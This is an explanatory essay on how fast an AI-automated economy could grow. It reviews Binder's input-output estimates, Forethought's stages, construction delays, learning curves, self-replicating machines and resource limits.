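For computing, Binder starts from an estimate that 10^15 calculations per second can match a human brain, the same figure that Erdil and Besiroglu used. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and would replace 130 workers under this estimate. That is about 5 cents of computing equipment per dollar of annual wages. On these figures, the server would earn back its cost in two to three weeks, although Binder puts it at about a week.

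The two-industry example shows why these costs matter so little. Suppose wages are 30% of the value of output in both industries. At 15 cents of capital per dollar of wages, robots and computing add only 0.045 to the existing 0.8 or 1.5 of capital per dollar of output, so the growth rate falls only from 0.55 to 0.52. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, they add 0.45, and growth falls to 0.35. Binder's own results fall similarly, from 0.61 to 0.56 and then to 0.33.

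He writes in his August article that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. This is hard to reconcile with his table, where the same increase cuts growth by about 40% and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Growth would still be explosive at that slower rate.

The price of robots is uncertain. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that a humanoid robot currently costs about $100,000 and that perhaps 10,000 are made each year. He assumes that costs fall by about 20% each time production doubles, so production would have to rise about 40-fold, to some 420,000 a year, before the cost reached $30,000. Binder points to a child-sized humanoid that Unitree already sells for roughly $13,500, and to Tesla's reported target price of $20,000 for the adult-sized Optimus. But Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality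 Check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first Optimus production lines, and that Elon Musk expected Optimus to be the hardest product the company had ever scaled up.

Computing is the larger uncertainty. Plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be a hundred times Binder's central figure. In the two-industry example, this would cut growth to 0.16 a year, a doubling time of more than four years. Binder thinks the central figure is more likely to be too high than too low, since AI already does many tasks with less computing than a brain would need and gets cheaper every year.

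### Does the result hold outside the US?

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinationals inflate measured output by shifting profits for tax reasons, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. Growth rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which gives doubling times of about 1 to 1.8 years.

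The US figure is 0.54 on these tables and 0.61 on the detailed ones, because broader categories mix industries that need a lot of capital with those that need little. The comparison between countries makes it unlikely that the result depends on something peculiar to American industry or accounting. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, since all 18 calculations assume that machines can take over every job without any other change in production. The comparison does not include China, the largest manufacturer.

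### Other estimates of the first doubling

Forethought made two rougher estimates of how quickly robots could first double their numbers. One starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value added with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all the value added became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Allowing for compounding shortens this to 1.4 years, and also allowing for wear of 10% a year lengthens it to 1.8. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as fast, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

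Binder reaches a similar figure without assuming any such gain in management. In his calculation, the speed comes from choosing the right mix of industries, whereas the manufacturing average includes food plants and oil refineries. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach, so the two results aren't independent.

The other estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because rapid growth would require new factories, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. It then halves the figure because AI would do the design and management work now included in a robot's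 price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a payback time of six months, and points out that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their earnings alone would allow.

Payback times, however, are a poor measure of how fast an industry could reproduce itself. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, yet his economy takes about a year to double, because robots are only 1.4% of its output and the rest of the equipment has to grow too. The payback figures also assume that robots' work will keep selling for what humans are paid, which is unlikely once there are many robots. Forethought gives this method less weight. Although both of its estimates come to about a year, it concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". It also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand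 was strong.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a joint. The world supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* gives a cruder calculation, which assumes that one humanoid uses the parts of about four industrial robot arms. At that ratio, the parts in the roughly 500,000 industrial robots installed in 2023 would make about 125,000 humanoids a year. The article also reports that even the most successful companies have deployed only a handful of humanoids, in controlled pilot projects.

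Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027, when makers would be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. They consider 5–10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 if suppliers of reducers expand aggressively. Annual production would then grow 25- to 50-fold in three years, doubling every six to eight months. That is faster than Binder's maximum for the whole economy at current hours, but a small industry can grow faster for a while by taking parts, workers and factories from other industries. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their study can't confirm or refute Binder's steady rate. It does suggest that the supply of robots need not limit the early stages.

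### Would an automated economy still use 2017 methods?

Binder's calculation assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it used other existing or historical methods. His central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

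The change he trusts most is to stop building things that exist only because people work there, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With faster construction, this change is enough to bring growth to 0.88 a year. A second change is to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so for most of its working life the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock. A third is to bring the management of average plants up to the standard of the best ones. The fourth is to use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computing would cost only about 8% of the wages they replace. All four changes together bring growth to 1.28 a year.

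History supports the last of these. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers replaced workers with machines. A steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery was more expensive to run than one with five workers and a lot of machinery, but it needed less capital per ton of steel. Cheap robots would make the older method attractive again. Binder models 97 comparable industries with a choice of methods from five different years. With three of the changes above added, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year.

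These higher figures are much less secure than the original ones. Binder's limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements. His estimates of how easily industries swap machines for labour come from small changes in wages, but he applies them to a fall of more than 90%. Still, errors in these assumptions would push the growth rate below the original figures only if the new methods were worse than the old ones, and firms could keep using the old ones. The main risk of slower growth is that the same methods need more capital as production expands, for example because the best ores run out.

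### The weight of chips

The tables cover 398 industries, but data on capital exist for only about 70 broader groups, so Binder gives each industry its group's average. This treats a chip plant as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than the electronics industry as a whole, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories.

A rough calculation suggests that this error is tolerable. Electronics makes up 6.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix. If it needed three times as much capital as Binder assumes, and the assumed amount is about average across industries, the economy would need about 13% more capital in total, and growth with priced labour would fall from 0.56 to about 0.49 a year. If AI also needed far more chips than expected, the two errors would multiply, and the effect could be several times larger.

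Binder's third part gives chip plants and other slow industries their own construction and start-up times, which barely changes the overall rate. But a steady growth rate assumes that every industry is already the right size. Chipmaking depends on very specialised machines, and the maximum rate doesn't measure how quickly the makers of those machines could expand from their current size.

### From a possible rate to a likely one

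Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That describes the method fairly. Most growth models include someone who weighs consumption today against consumption later, but nobody in von Neumann's model decides whether to build the factories. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, it deals with the simpler question of which constant growth rates are feasible and which of them is highest.

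Binder's one-year doubling time is an estimate of the fastest an automated economy could grow with today's methods, not a forecast. He calls it conservative, but it is conservative only in comparison with an economy that improves those methods. He also argues that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. But a fully automated economy would also grow slowly if its owners consumed nearly everything it made, or if governments refused permission for most new factories.

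## Getting there from today's economy

Binder's maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's American economy has far too few machine makers and steel mills, and far too many shops, restaurants and houses. In the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, primary metals' share is 11 times (6.7% instead of 0.6%) and construction's is four times (19.5% instead of 4.7%). Shops and restaurants can't produce steel, so the economy first has to build more mills, and it starts with few machines to build them with.

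Growth would therefore begin well below the maximum, even if machines could do every job starting tomorrow. Research on AI and growth often skips this phase. In an early version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek say they focus on long-run effects, not the transition.

### A small automated sector that builds itself up

Binder starts with a simple calculation. Investors set up an automated sector, in which robots run factories that make more robots and factories. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the maximum rate g. It also receives a fraction i of the ordinary economy's yearly output Y, which stays constant:

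change in K = gK + iY

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The automated sector matches today's economy when K reaches vY, where v is capital per unit of annual output. Total output has then doubled. Solving for t gives

years to match today's economy = ln(1 + gv/i) / g

With g at 0.6, v at 3 and i at 13%, gv/i is about 13.8. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 2.7, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 4.5 years. The table shows the result for other values, with v still at 3.

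| Share of today's output invested (i) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 5% | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit because that share of US output now goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. Most of the rest is consumer goods and services that are of no use in a robot factory.

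With g at 0.6, cutting the investment 130-fold, from 13% to 0.1%, less than triples the time. The cut amounts to about seven halvings of i, and each halving sets the sector back by at most one doubling, which takes 1.2 years at that rate. The sector builds most of its capital itself. Even in the 13% case, outside investment adds up to only a fifth of the sector's capital after 4.5 years.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the new sector needs capital worth 3 years of today's output to match that output. A sector that grows at a rate of 0.6 a year by reinvesting everything must produce 0.6 units of net output a year per unit of capital, so it would need only about 1.7 years' worth. This shortens the 13% case to 3.6 years.

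In other respects the formula is too optimistic, especially for small investments. A tenth of a percent of US output is about $30 billion a year, and a single leading-edge chip plant can cost most of that. A sector this small could not contain a whole supply chain, so it would have to buy chips and many other parts from outside until it had grown. The formula also treats a dollar's worth of new houses as equivalent to a dollar's worth of machine tools, although builders can't simply switch to making machine tools.

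### Binder's model with 71 industries

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* deals with the mismatch between industries by modelling the transition industry by industry. Binder uses official tables with 71 industries because the 398-industry tables make the calculation too slow. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. New investment can't exceed what is left after the economy has supplied its factories with materials, replaced worn-out equipment and provided everyone with today's level of consumption. Net exports also stay at today's level, so American industry has to make all the extra equipment.

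The planner needs a goal, but the choice of goal matters very little. A planner who ultimately wants as many shoes as possible should spend most of the time building up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoe factories near the end. A planner who wants as much electricity as possible should spend most of the time the same way. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a motorway, because on a long journey it is faster to drive to the motorway first, even if it isn't on the direct route. The theorem applies only when the planner looks far enough ahead, so someone who wants more shoes next year should build shoe factories now.

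In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities (electricity, gas and water) take the longest of the four industries that Binder follows closely. Utilities are slow because they are already a large industry, which leaves the planner less unused potential to redirect towards them, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Binder takes the output of utilities as the best single measure of the size of the economy, since every industry needs energy.

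| Output of utilities | Free labour, current hours | Robots and computing at their estimated cost, current hours | The same, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4× | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8× | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At current hours, with robots and computing at their estimated cost, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. The maximum growth rate on these 71-industry tables is 0.53 a year, or a doubling time of 1.3 years. After three doublings the economy is growing almost that fast, and most of the delay comes before the first doubling is complete.

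Round-the-clock use shortens the first doubling by almost two years, but it would be hard to arrange in the first year, when there would be few robots to work the night shifts.

In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years. With round-the-clock use, it reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder compares this with Denain and Rivière's study of humanoid suppliers, which looked at components rather than input-output tables. If production grew at the pace they consider plausible, manufacturers would have built roughly 5–8 million humanoids after three years and around 20 million after four, similar to the path in the model. Robots hold back the model's expansion much less than energy and raw materials do.

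Industries other than energy also limit growth. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which studies a faster-growing economy, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Machine tools and steel then become the limiting industries.

The main weakness of the 71-industry model is that it treats each category as one pool of equipment. Electrical transformers share a category with household appliances, and gas turbines share one with farm machinery. The planner can therefore use a washing-machine factory to make up a shortage of transformers. A real economy would first have to convert the factory or build a new one, so the early years would probably go more slowly than the table shows.

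### Construction delays

These results assume that new equipment starts working as soon as industry has made it. In reality, a steel beam may sit in an unfinished factory for a year. If the delay is τ years and the economy grows at rate g, the economy will be e^(gτ) times larger by the time the beam is of any use. To keep up, industry must always have that much more capital under construction. In the one-good economy, leaving out wear, the growth rate falls from 1/v to

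g = (1/v) × e^(−gτ)

The growth rate g appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more expensive, and waiting in turn slows growth. A computer can solve the equation by guessing g, calculating the right-hand side and repeating until the two sides agree. Some illustrative results:

| Growth rate without delay | Delay of 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
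| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 2.4 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

If everything takes two years to install, an economy that would otherwise grow at 3% a year is hardly affected, but a growth rate of 0.6 per year falls by nearly half and one of 2.4 by almost three quarters. Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, machines that would double the growth rate from 1.2 to 2.4 if installed instantly raise it only from 0.47 to 0.65. This matters for Binder's later estimates of how much faster an economy could grow with improved production methods.

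*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same method to the 398-industry tables, with one delay for construction and another for everything else. With round-the-clock use and equipment that takes about five weeks to enter service, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.66 with a six-month construction delay, 0.59 with a one-year delay and 0.48 with a two-year delay.

These delays are average waits, which Binder estimates are about half as long as construction because materials arrive throughout the project. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to build one in three to six months.

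The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delays and arrives at 0.68 a year. That figure assumes that permits take no time and that every project matches the fastest anyone has demonstrated, and it leaves out order backlogs. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years for one, and Binder counts only the three months. Leaving out backlogs is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, where every supplier is already the right size. During the transition, however, queues form because some suppliers are too small. The 71-industry model could in principle capture these queues, but its categories are too broad to show a shortage of transformers.

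Delays lengthen the transition by much more than their own duration. Binder tested them with round-the-clock use and with everything beyond today's consumption going into investment:

| Average delay | Utilities reach 2× | Utilities reach 4× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 6 months | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 7.8 years |

Each month of delay postpones the first doubling by more than three months. This is because the economy has to make machines that make more machines, which then make the parts for power plants, and each step can start only after the one before. In his August article, Binder says that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. This matches both the six-month row above and the earlier result for current hours without delays. He doesn't give a figure for current hours with delays, but if a six-month delay added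 the same 1.7 years there, the first doubling would take about six years.

Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for a mature robot economy, but construction by people usually takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the AI supercomputer Colossus took only 122 days to build, but that one to two years is more typical. Very large data centres take one to three years, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion cluster to take four or five. The first factories of an industrial explosion would resemble these projects more than the later robot-built factories, so the one-year row is a better guide to the early phase.

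### Scrapping existing buildings and machines

The US has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure, mostly in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of, such as housing, retail and healthcare. Binder tested whether the planner could save time by taking some of it apart. Scrapping a car factory, for example, would return a fraction of its construction work, machinery and electronics, which the planner could use as if industry had just produced them. The model treats converting the building to a new purpose the same way.

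This brings the doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large fraction of these assets. People are still using most of them, and the planner has to maintain today's consumption. Much of the rest is housing, which contains few of the things a steel mill needs. Letting people postpone purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods makes almost no difference either, because these account for less than 2% of consumption. A government that cut consumption sharply, as in a war, could free more equipment, though housing would still supply little of it.

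### How far could a real economy keep up with the planner?

Binder starts counting from the point when machines can do every job in production but have hardly begun to do so. Automation will probably arrive more gradually, with companies buying robots for the jobs robots can already do, and building power plants and chip plants for AI, before machines have learned the last jobs. In the simple model of the automated sector, with g at 0.6 and i at 13%, starting with a tenth of the necessary capital shortens the wait from 4.5 years to about three. But investors may need time to redirect their money, and robot crews will have to learn to build quickly. Binder mentions effects in both directions but leaves them out because he sees no good way to estimate them.

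The planner also knows in advance what every industry will need, and expands machine production before machines run short. In a market, shortages usually have to raise prices before investment shifts the same way, so the expansion would come later. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first and bring idle factories back into use. More people might even work in factories during the boom.

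They would also have to persuade firms to take enormous risks. Once an economy had doubled in size and completed the shift, it would produce about 30 times as much machinery as today. Many machine makers would expand cautiously, because one that expanded 30-fold and then found the demand was temporary would go bankrupt.

In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, such caution could make the transition fail, not just slow it. Optimistic investors bid up asset prices, which funds a surge of investment in AI, until they learn that they were too optimistic. If the economy has installed enough capital by then, it settles in a state with much more capital than before. Otherwise the transition fails, even though the technology is real. This failure cannot happen in Binder's model, because its planner has no beliefs to correct.

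Full automation would make such a failure less likely. Early robot factories would be very profitable if they worked as Binder assumes, so investors would soon have actual earnings to go by. Forethought also points to pressures to invest beyond private profit, namely military competition between rival states and the chance to relieve hunger and disease.

Not everyone has to take part. In the simple model, halving the number of willing investors delays the schedule by about a year, as long as the rest can build a complete supply chain. If everyone waits, each year of waiting delays the whole schedule by a year.

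## How better technology speeds up factories, and factories speed up AI

Binder's planner builds the automated economy with the production methods of 2017. Binder expects this assumption to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would vastly outnumber human minds by then and would invent better methods. Cheaper machines would let the stock of machines double sooner, and a larger industry would supply AI research with more chips, electricity and laboratories.

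### Improvements that need no new science

The first improvements could come from the existing methods that raise growth to between 1 and 2 a year in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Once people leave the workplace, the largest saving in capital comes from offices and other commercial buildings. Lighter buildings also provide about half of the gain from cheaper, shorter-lived capital. When Binder lets industries replace machinery with cheap robot labour, half of them cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half.

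By improving management, AI could close only about a third of the gap between average American plants and the best tenth, which get at least 50% more output from the same inputs. The rest of the gap reflects things like location, pricing and errors in the data. Gains that merely save labour would add little to growth, because labour would already be cheap.

An economy can make each of these changes only once. To keep accelerating, it has to keep making its machines cheaper.

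### Learning curves

Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time the total number ever made doubles. For example, the price of solar panels fell about 20% each time the world's installed capacity doubled, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*.

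When machines build machines, lower costs also shorten the doubling time. If every kind of machine becomes 20% cheaper, v falls by 20%, and the stock needs 20% less time to double (leaving out wear). Suppose the first doubling of the robot stock takes a year. The second takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64, and all the doublings together take

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into five years, so the equation has a singularity. The same happens with any other fixed percentage. At 5% per doubling, the singularity comes after 20 years, and at 1% after a century.

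Forethought found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so it used figures from other industries. The last two columns convert these figures into the terms of the example.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Singularity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% | 1.03 years |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% | 2 years |
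| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | 2–4 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 4.8 years |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | 3.4–7.7 years |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | 3.4–15 years |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | 2–15 years |

The investment firm ARK Invest does not publish the data behind its robot figure. The figures for chips and the whole economy are based on research spending instead of units produced, so they apply only if research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

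Another reason for caution is that when an industry grows at a steady pace, a cost that falls with each doubling looks the same as a cost that falls each year. An industry that doubles every two years and gets 20% cheaper each time also gets about 11% cheaper every year. But the two patterns would give very different forecasts for an industrial explosion. The learning curve predicts a singularity after five years, whereas if costs fell by 11% a year regardless of output, doublings would still take about seven months at that point.

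### Why the series has to break

Forethought extrapolated its learning rates over a billionfold expansion, from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to roughly the number that sunlight could power. Starting from one year, the doubling time fell to a few days with the slowest learning rate, a few hours with the middle one and less than a second with the fastest. No industry could mine ore, ship parts and assemble robots in under a second, so the fastest extrapolation must break down before the expansion is complete.

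The doubling time could stop falling if some types of capital improve more slowly than robots, which Forethought names as a big uncertainty. If half of the capital in the 20% example were buildings that never got cheaper, the doubling time would fall towards six months but not below it.

Waiting times also break the series. The table adds the formula for construction delays from the previous section to the 20% example.

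| | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10th doubling | 49 days | 130 days |
| 20th doubling | 5 days | 54 days |
| 30th doubling | 14 hours | 31 days |
| Time for all 30 | 5 years | 10.4 years |

With the delay, which is the minimum generation time that Ord described, doublings keep getting shorter, but so slowly that infinitely many of them would take forever. Thirty doublings, a billionfold expansion, still take only about ten years. A delay can therefore remove the singularity but still allow enormous growth, if the economy doesn't run short of energy or materials first.

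### Forethought's three stages

In Forethought's account, the industrial explosion starts with AI directing human workers. AI systems watch manual workers through phone cameras and sensors, advise them in real time and coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. Office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would multiply physical output by about ten.

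The tenfold figure looks high. Forethought gets its threefold gain from better-run firms by comparing average firms with exceptional ones, whereas Binder's method gives only about 10% once he excludes differences that AI couldn't remove. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and workplaces to produce twice as much.

In the second stage, robots gradually take over physical work until factories can reproduce without human labour. Many early robots may be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could have whatever shape works best. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought expects a move towards smaller machines because small things are faster to build. One reason is that they have more surface area for their weight, so they can absorb materials faster.

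Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion, partly because physical tasks are varied and data on them is scarce. It would also grow more slowly at first, because developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. Despite this slower start, in Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill treat factories as a better candidate than software for self-reinforcing improvement.

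### How fast could machines ultimately copy themselves?

Forethought uses biology to estimate how fast self-copying machines could multiply. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought therefore takes days or weeks as the machines' fastest doubling time.

Plants are a fairer comparison for an industrial economy than animals, which eat food that other organisms have already made. A commenter on Forethought's note mentions duckweed, which doubles within days using sunlight, and sees no hard physical reason why solar panels should need a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them.

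The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how short this energy payback time could become. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it needs ten days to supply the energy for another panel. If all the energy went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most a tenth per day, doubling every seven days at the fastest.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a system that uses a thin plastic solar film lasting one year, with batteries and power lines to supply users 1,000 km away. If the materials were made with today's processes, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about 10 days. If making the materials took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would fall to about three days.

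Factories make the limit stricter because building them takes energy, and in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have made few products to spread that energy over. With factories and processing delays included, the 1,000 km system could double every 16 days at best, and Binder's other designs every 9 to 23 days.

These limits apply only to energy supply. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles could be slower because their supply chains are longer, and he finds them harder to analyse from first principles. The panels also rely on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale.

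Older designs for self-copying machines suggest much slower replication. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a machine 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. Without nanoscale manufacturing, machines a metre or more across would therefore need months or years to copy themselves. But designs vary widely around this trend. A 100-ton lunar factory designed for NASA would take one year, while a 443-ton space probe would take 54 years. Both are paper designs, so they don't show how fast a working machine would copy itself.

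An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests making everything in the economy physically smaller. Many industrial processes run five times faster when everything is five times smaller, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The engineer estimates that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks and produce full-sized goods once it had grown.

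### What factories give back to AI

A growing industry could sustain an intelligence explosion that would otherwise fade. In the earlier example with β at 2 and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency took twice as long as the last, because research became four times as hard while the number of AI researchers only doubled.

Now let the stock of chips double every year. Software that doubles in the same year also doubles the number of researchers each chip can run, so the number of AI researchers quadruples and exactly matches the rising difficulty. For any β above 1 (with λ at 1), software growth settles at

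growth rate of software = growth rate of chips / (β − 1)

With β at 1.5, software would grow twice as fast as the stock of chips. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, better software would also speed up chip research and production, so the growth rate of chips would rise too.

Factories can also build test equipment and laboratories, and supply the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. This help could arrive late because electricity takes about four years to double in Binder's transition, although AI companies could get more of it sooner by outbidding other users.

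### When thinking is no longer scarce

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model production as needing both physical capital and thinking. Physical capital includes chips, robots and ordinary machines, while thinking comes from people or AI software. Once AI can do every essential task, human thinking no longer limits production, and physical capital becomes the scarce input.

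An illustrative calculation of how income would shift assumes that physical capital is fixed, that human and AI thinking are perfect substitutes, and that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and capital is 0.5.

| AI thinking relative to human thinking | Income share of physical capital | Of people | Of AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Equal | 50% | 25% | 25% |
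| 2 times | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 9 times | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| 99 times | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% |

AI's share first rises as it takes over work from people, then falls as thinking becomes abundant and more of it adds little without more machines. Growiec and colleagues conclude that redistribution would have to take from the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots.

Capital's share approaches 100% only if AI thinking keeps growing faster than the stock of machines. If an industrial explosion made that stock grow equally fast, the shares would stop changing. Growiec and colleagues note that a shortage of robots could raise manual workers' wages for a while. Forethought expects AI to direct human labour during this period.

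### Could superintelligent research skip the slow stages?

Forethought considers it possible that AI will develop advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion begins. The size of today's industry would then matter very little. A one-gram replicator that doubled every week would grow to a billion tonnes in about 50 weeks, if it had enough energy and materials. AI researchers might design such a machine largely in simulation, and living cells already show that very small replicators are possible.

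The main objection is that researchers have to test physical inventions, and some tests take a long time however clever the researcher is. Binder's batteries, for example, need a catalyst that lasts a year, but experiments have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. Materials production has also been hard to improve. Manufacturers still make titanium by an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely reduced this.

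Those were human efforts, so they don't show what superintelligence could achieve. But they make it risky to assume that more thinking would quickly solve every engineering problem. It seems easier to defend a partial shortcut, in which AI improves designs, factory layouts and existing machines before the first robot factories have doubled many times. To skip autonomous factories, AI would need to design a working replicator with few physical trials, and no growth model estimates how likely that is.

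Existing models each cover only part of the exchange between research and industry:

| Link | *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Forethought's note | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines build more machines | Yes, by industry | Yes | Yes |
| New technology keeps making machines cheaper | No, only one-off changes | Yes, through learning curves | Yes, through research |
| AI improves AI | No | No | Yes |
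| Industry supplies AI research | No | Described, not calculated | Yes |
| Construction takes time | Yes | Only for the first doublings | No |

Binder's economy produces chips, but only to replace workers. In a comment posted as djbinder, he says he assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, researchers in one field help other fields. Their co-author Basil Halperin described this link as a key issue on the podcast Justified Posteriors. But new equipment starts work immediately in their model, which would no longer produce a singularity if every loop included a minimum construction time.

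## Land, energy and minerals

Self-copying factories also need space, ore and energy. They can make more machines but not more land or richer copper deposits. Growth models usually represent this with one input in fixed supply, which economists call land even when it stands for natural resources in general. After full automation, with robots counted as part of capital K, the Cobb-Douglas formula becomes

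Y = A K^α W^(1−α)

where W is the fixed amount of land and 1 − α is land's share of income. As machines multiply, each has less land to work with, so output per machine changes in proportion to K^(α−1). With land's share at 5%, a thousandfold increase in machines multiplies output per machine by 1000^(−0.05), or 0.71. The table shows output per machine as a percentage of its starting level. Its last two columns set the elasticity of substitution σ to 0.5, so machines replace land poorly.

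| Growth in machines | 5% land share, σ = 1 | 20% land share, σ = 1 | 5% land share, σ = 0.5 | Land's later share of income, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 97% | 87% | 95% | 10% |
| 10× | 89% | 63% | 69% | 34% |
| 100× | 79% | 40% | 17% | 84% |
| 1,000× | 71% | 25% | 2% | 98% |

Lower output per machine slows copying. The two-industry economy from the input-output example grew at 0.55 a year. With no progress in technology, a thousandfold expansion would cut that rate to 0.36 if land's share were 5% and to 0.06 if it were 20%.

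### Why a small share today is weak evidence

Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising appreciably. A small share today does not show how much resources will limit later growth, because both 5% cases in the table start from the same share. After one doubling they are still hard to tell apart, with output per machine at 97% and 95% of its original level. After a thousandfold expansion, it is 71% in one case and 2% in the other. Total output in the second case is then close to its ceiling of 20 times the starting level, the same ceiling as for hard-to-replace human tasks.

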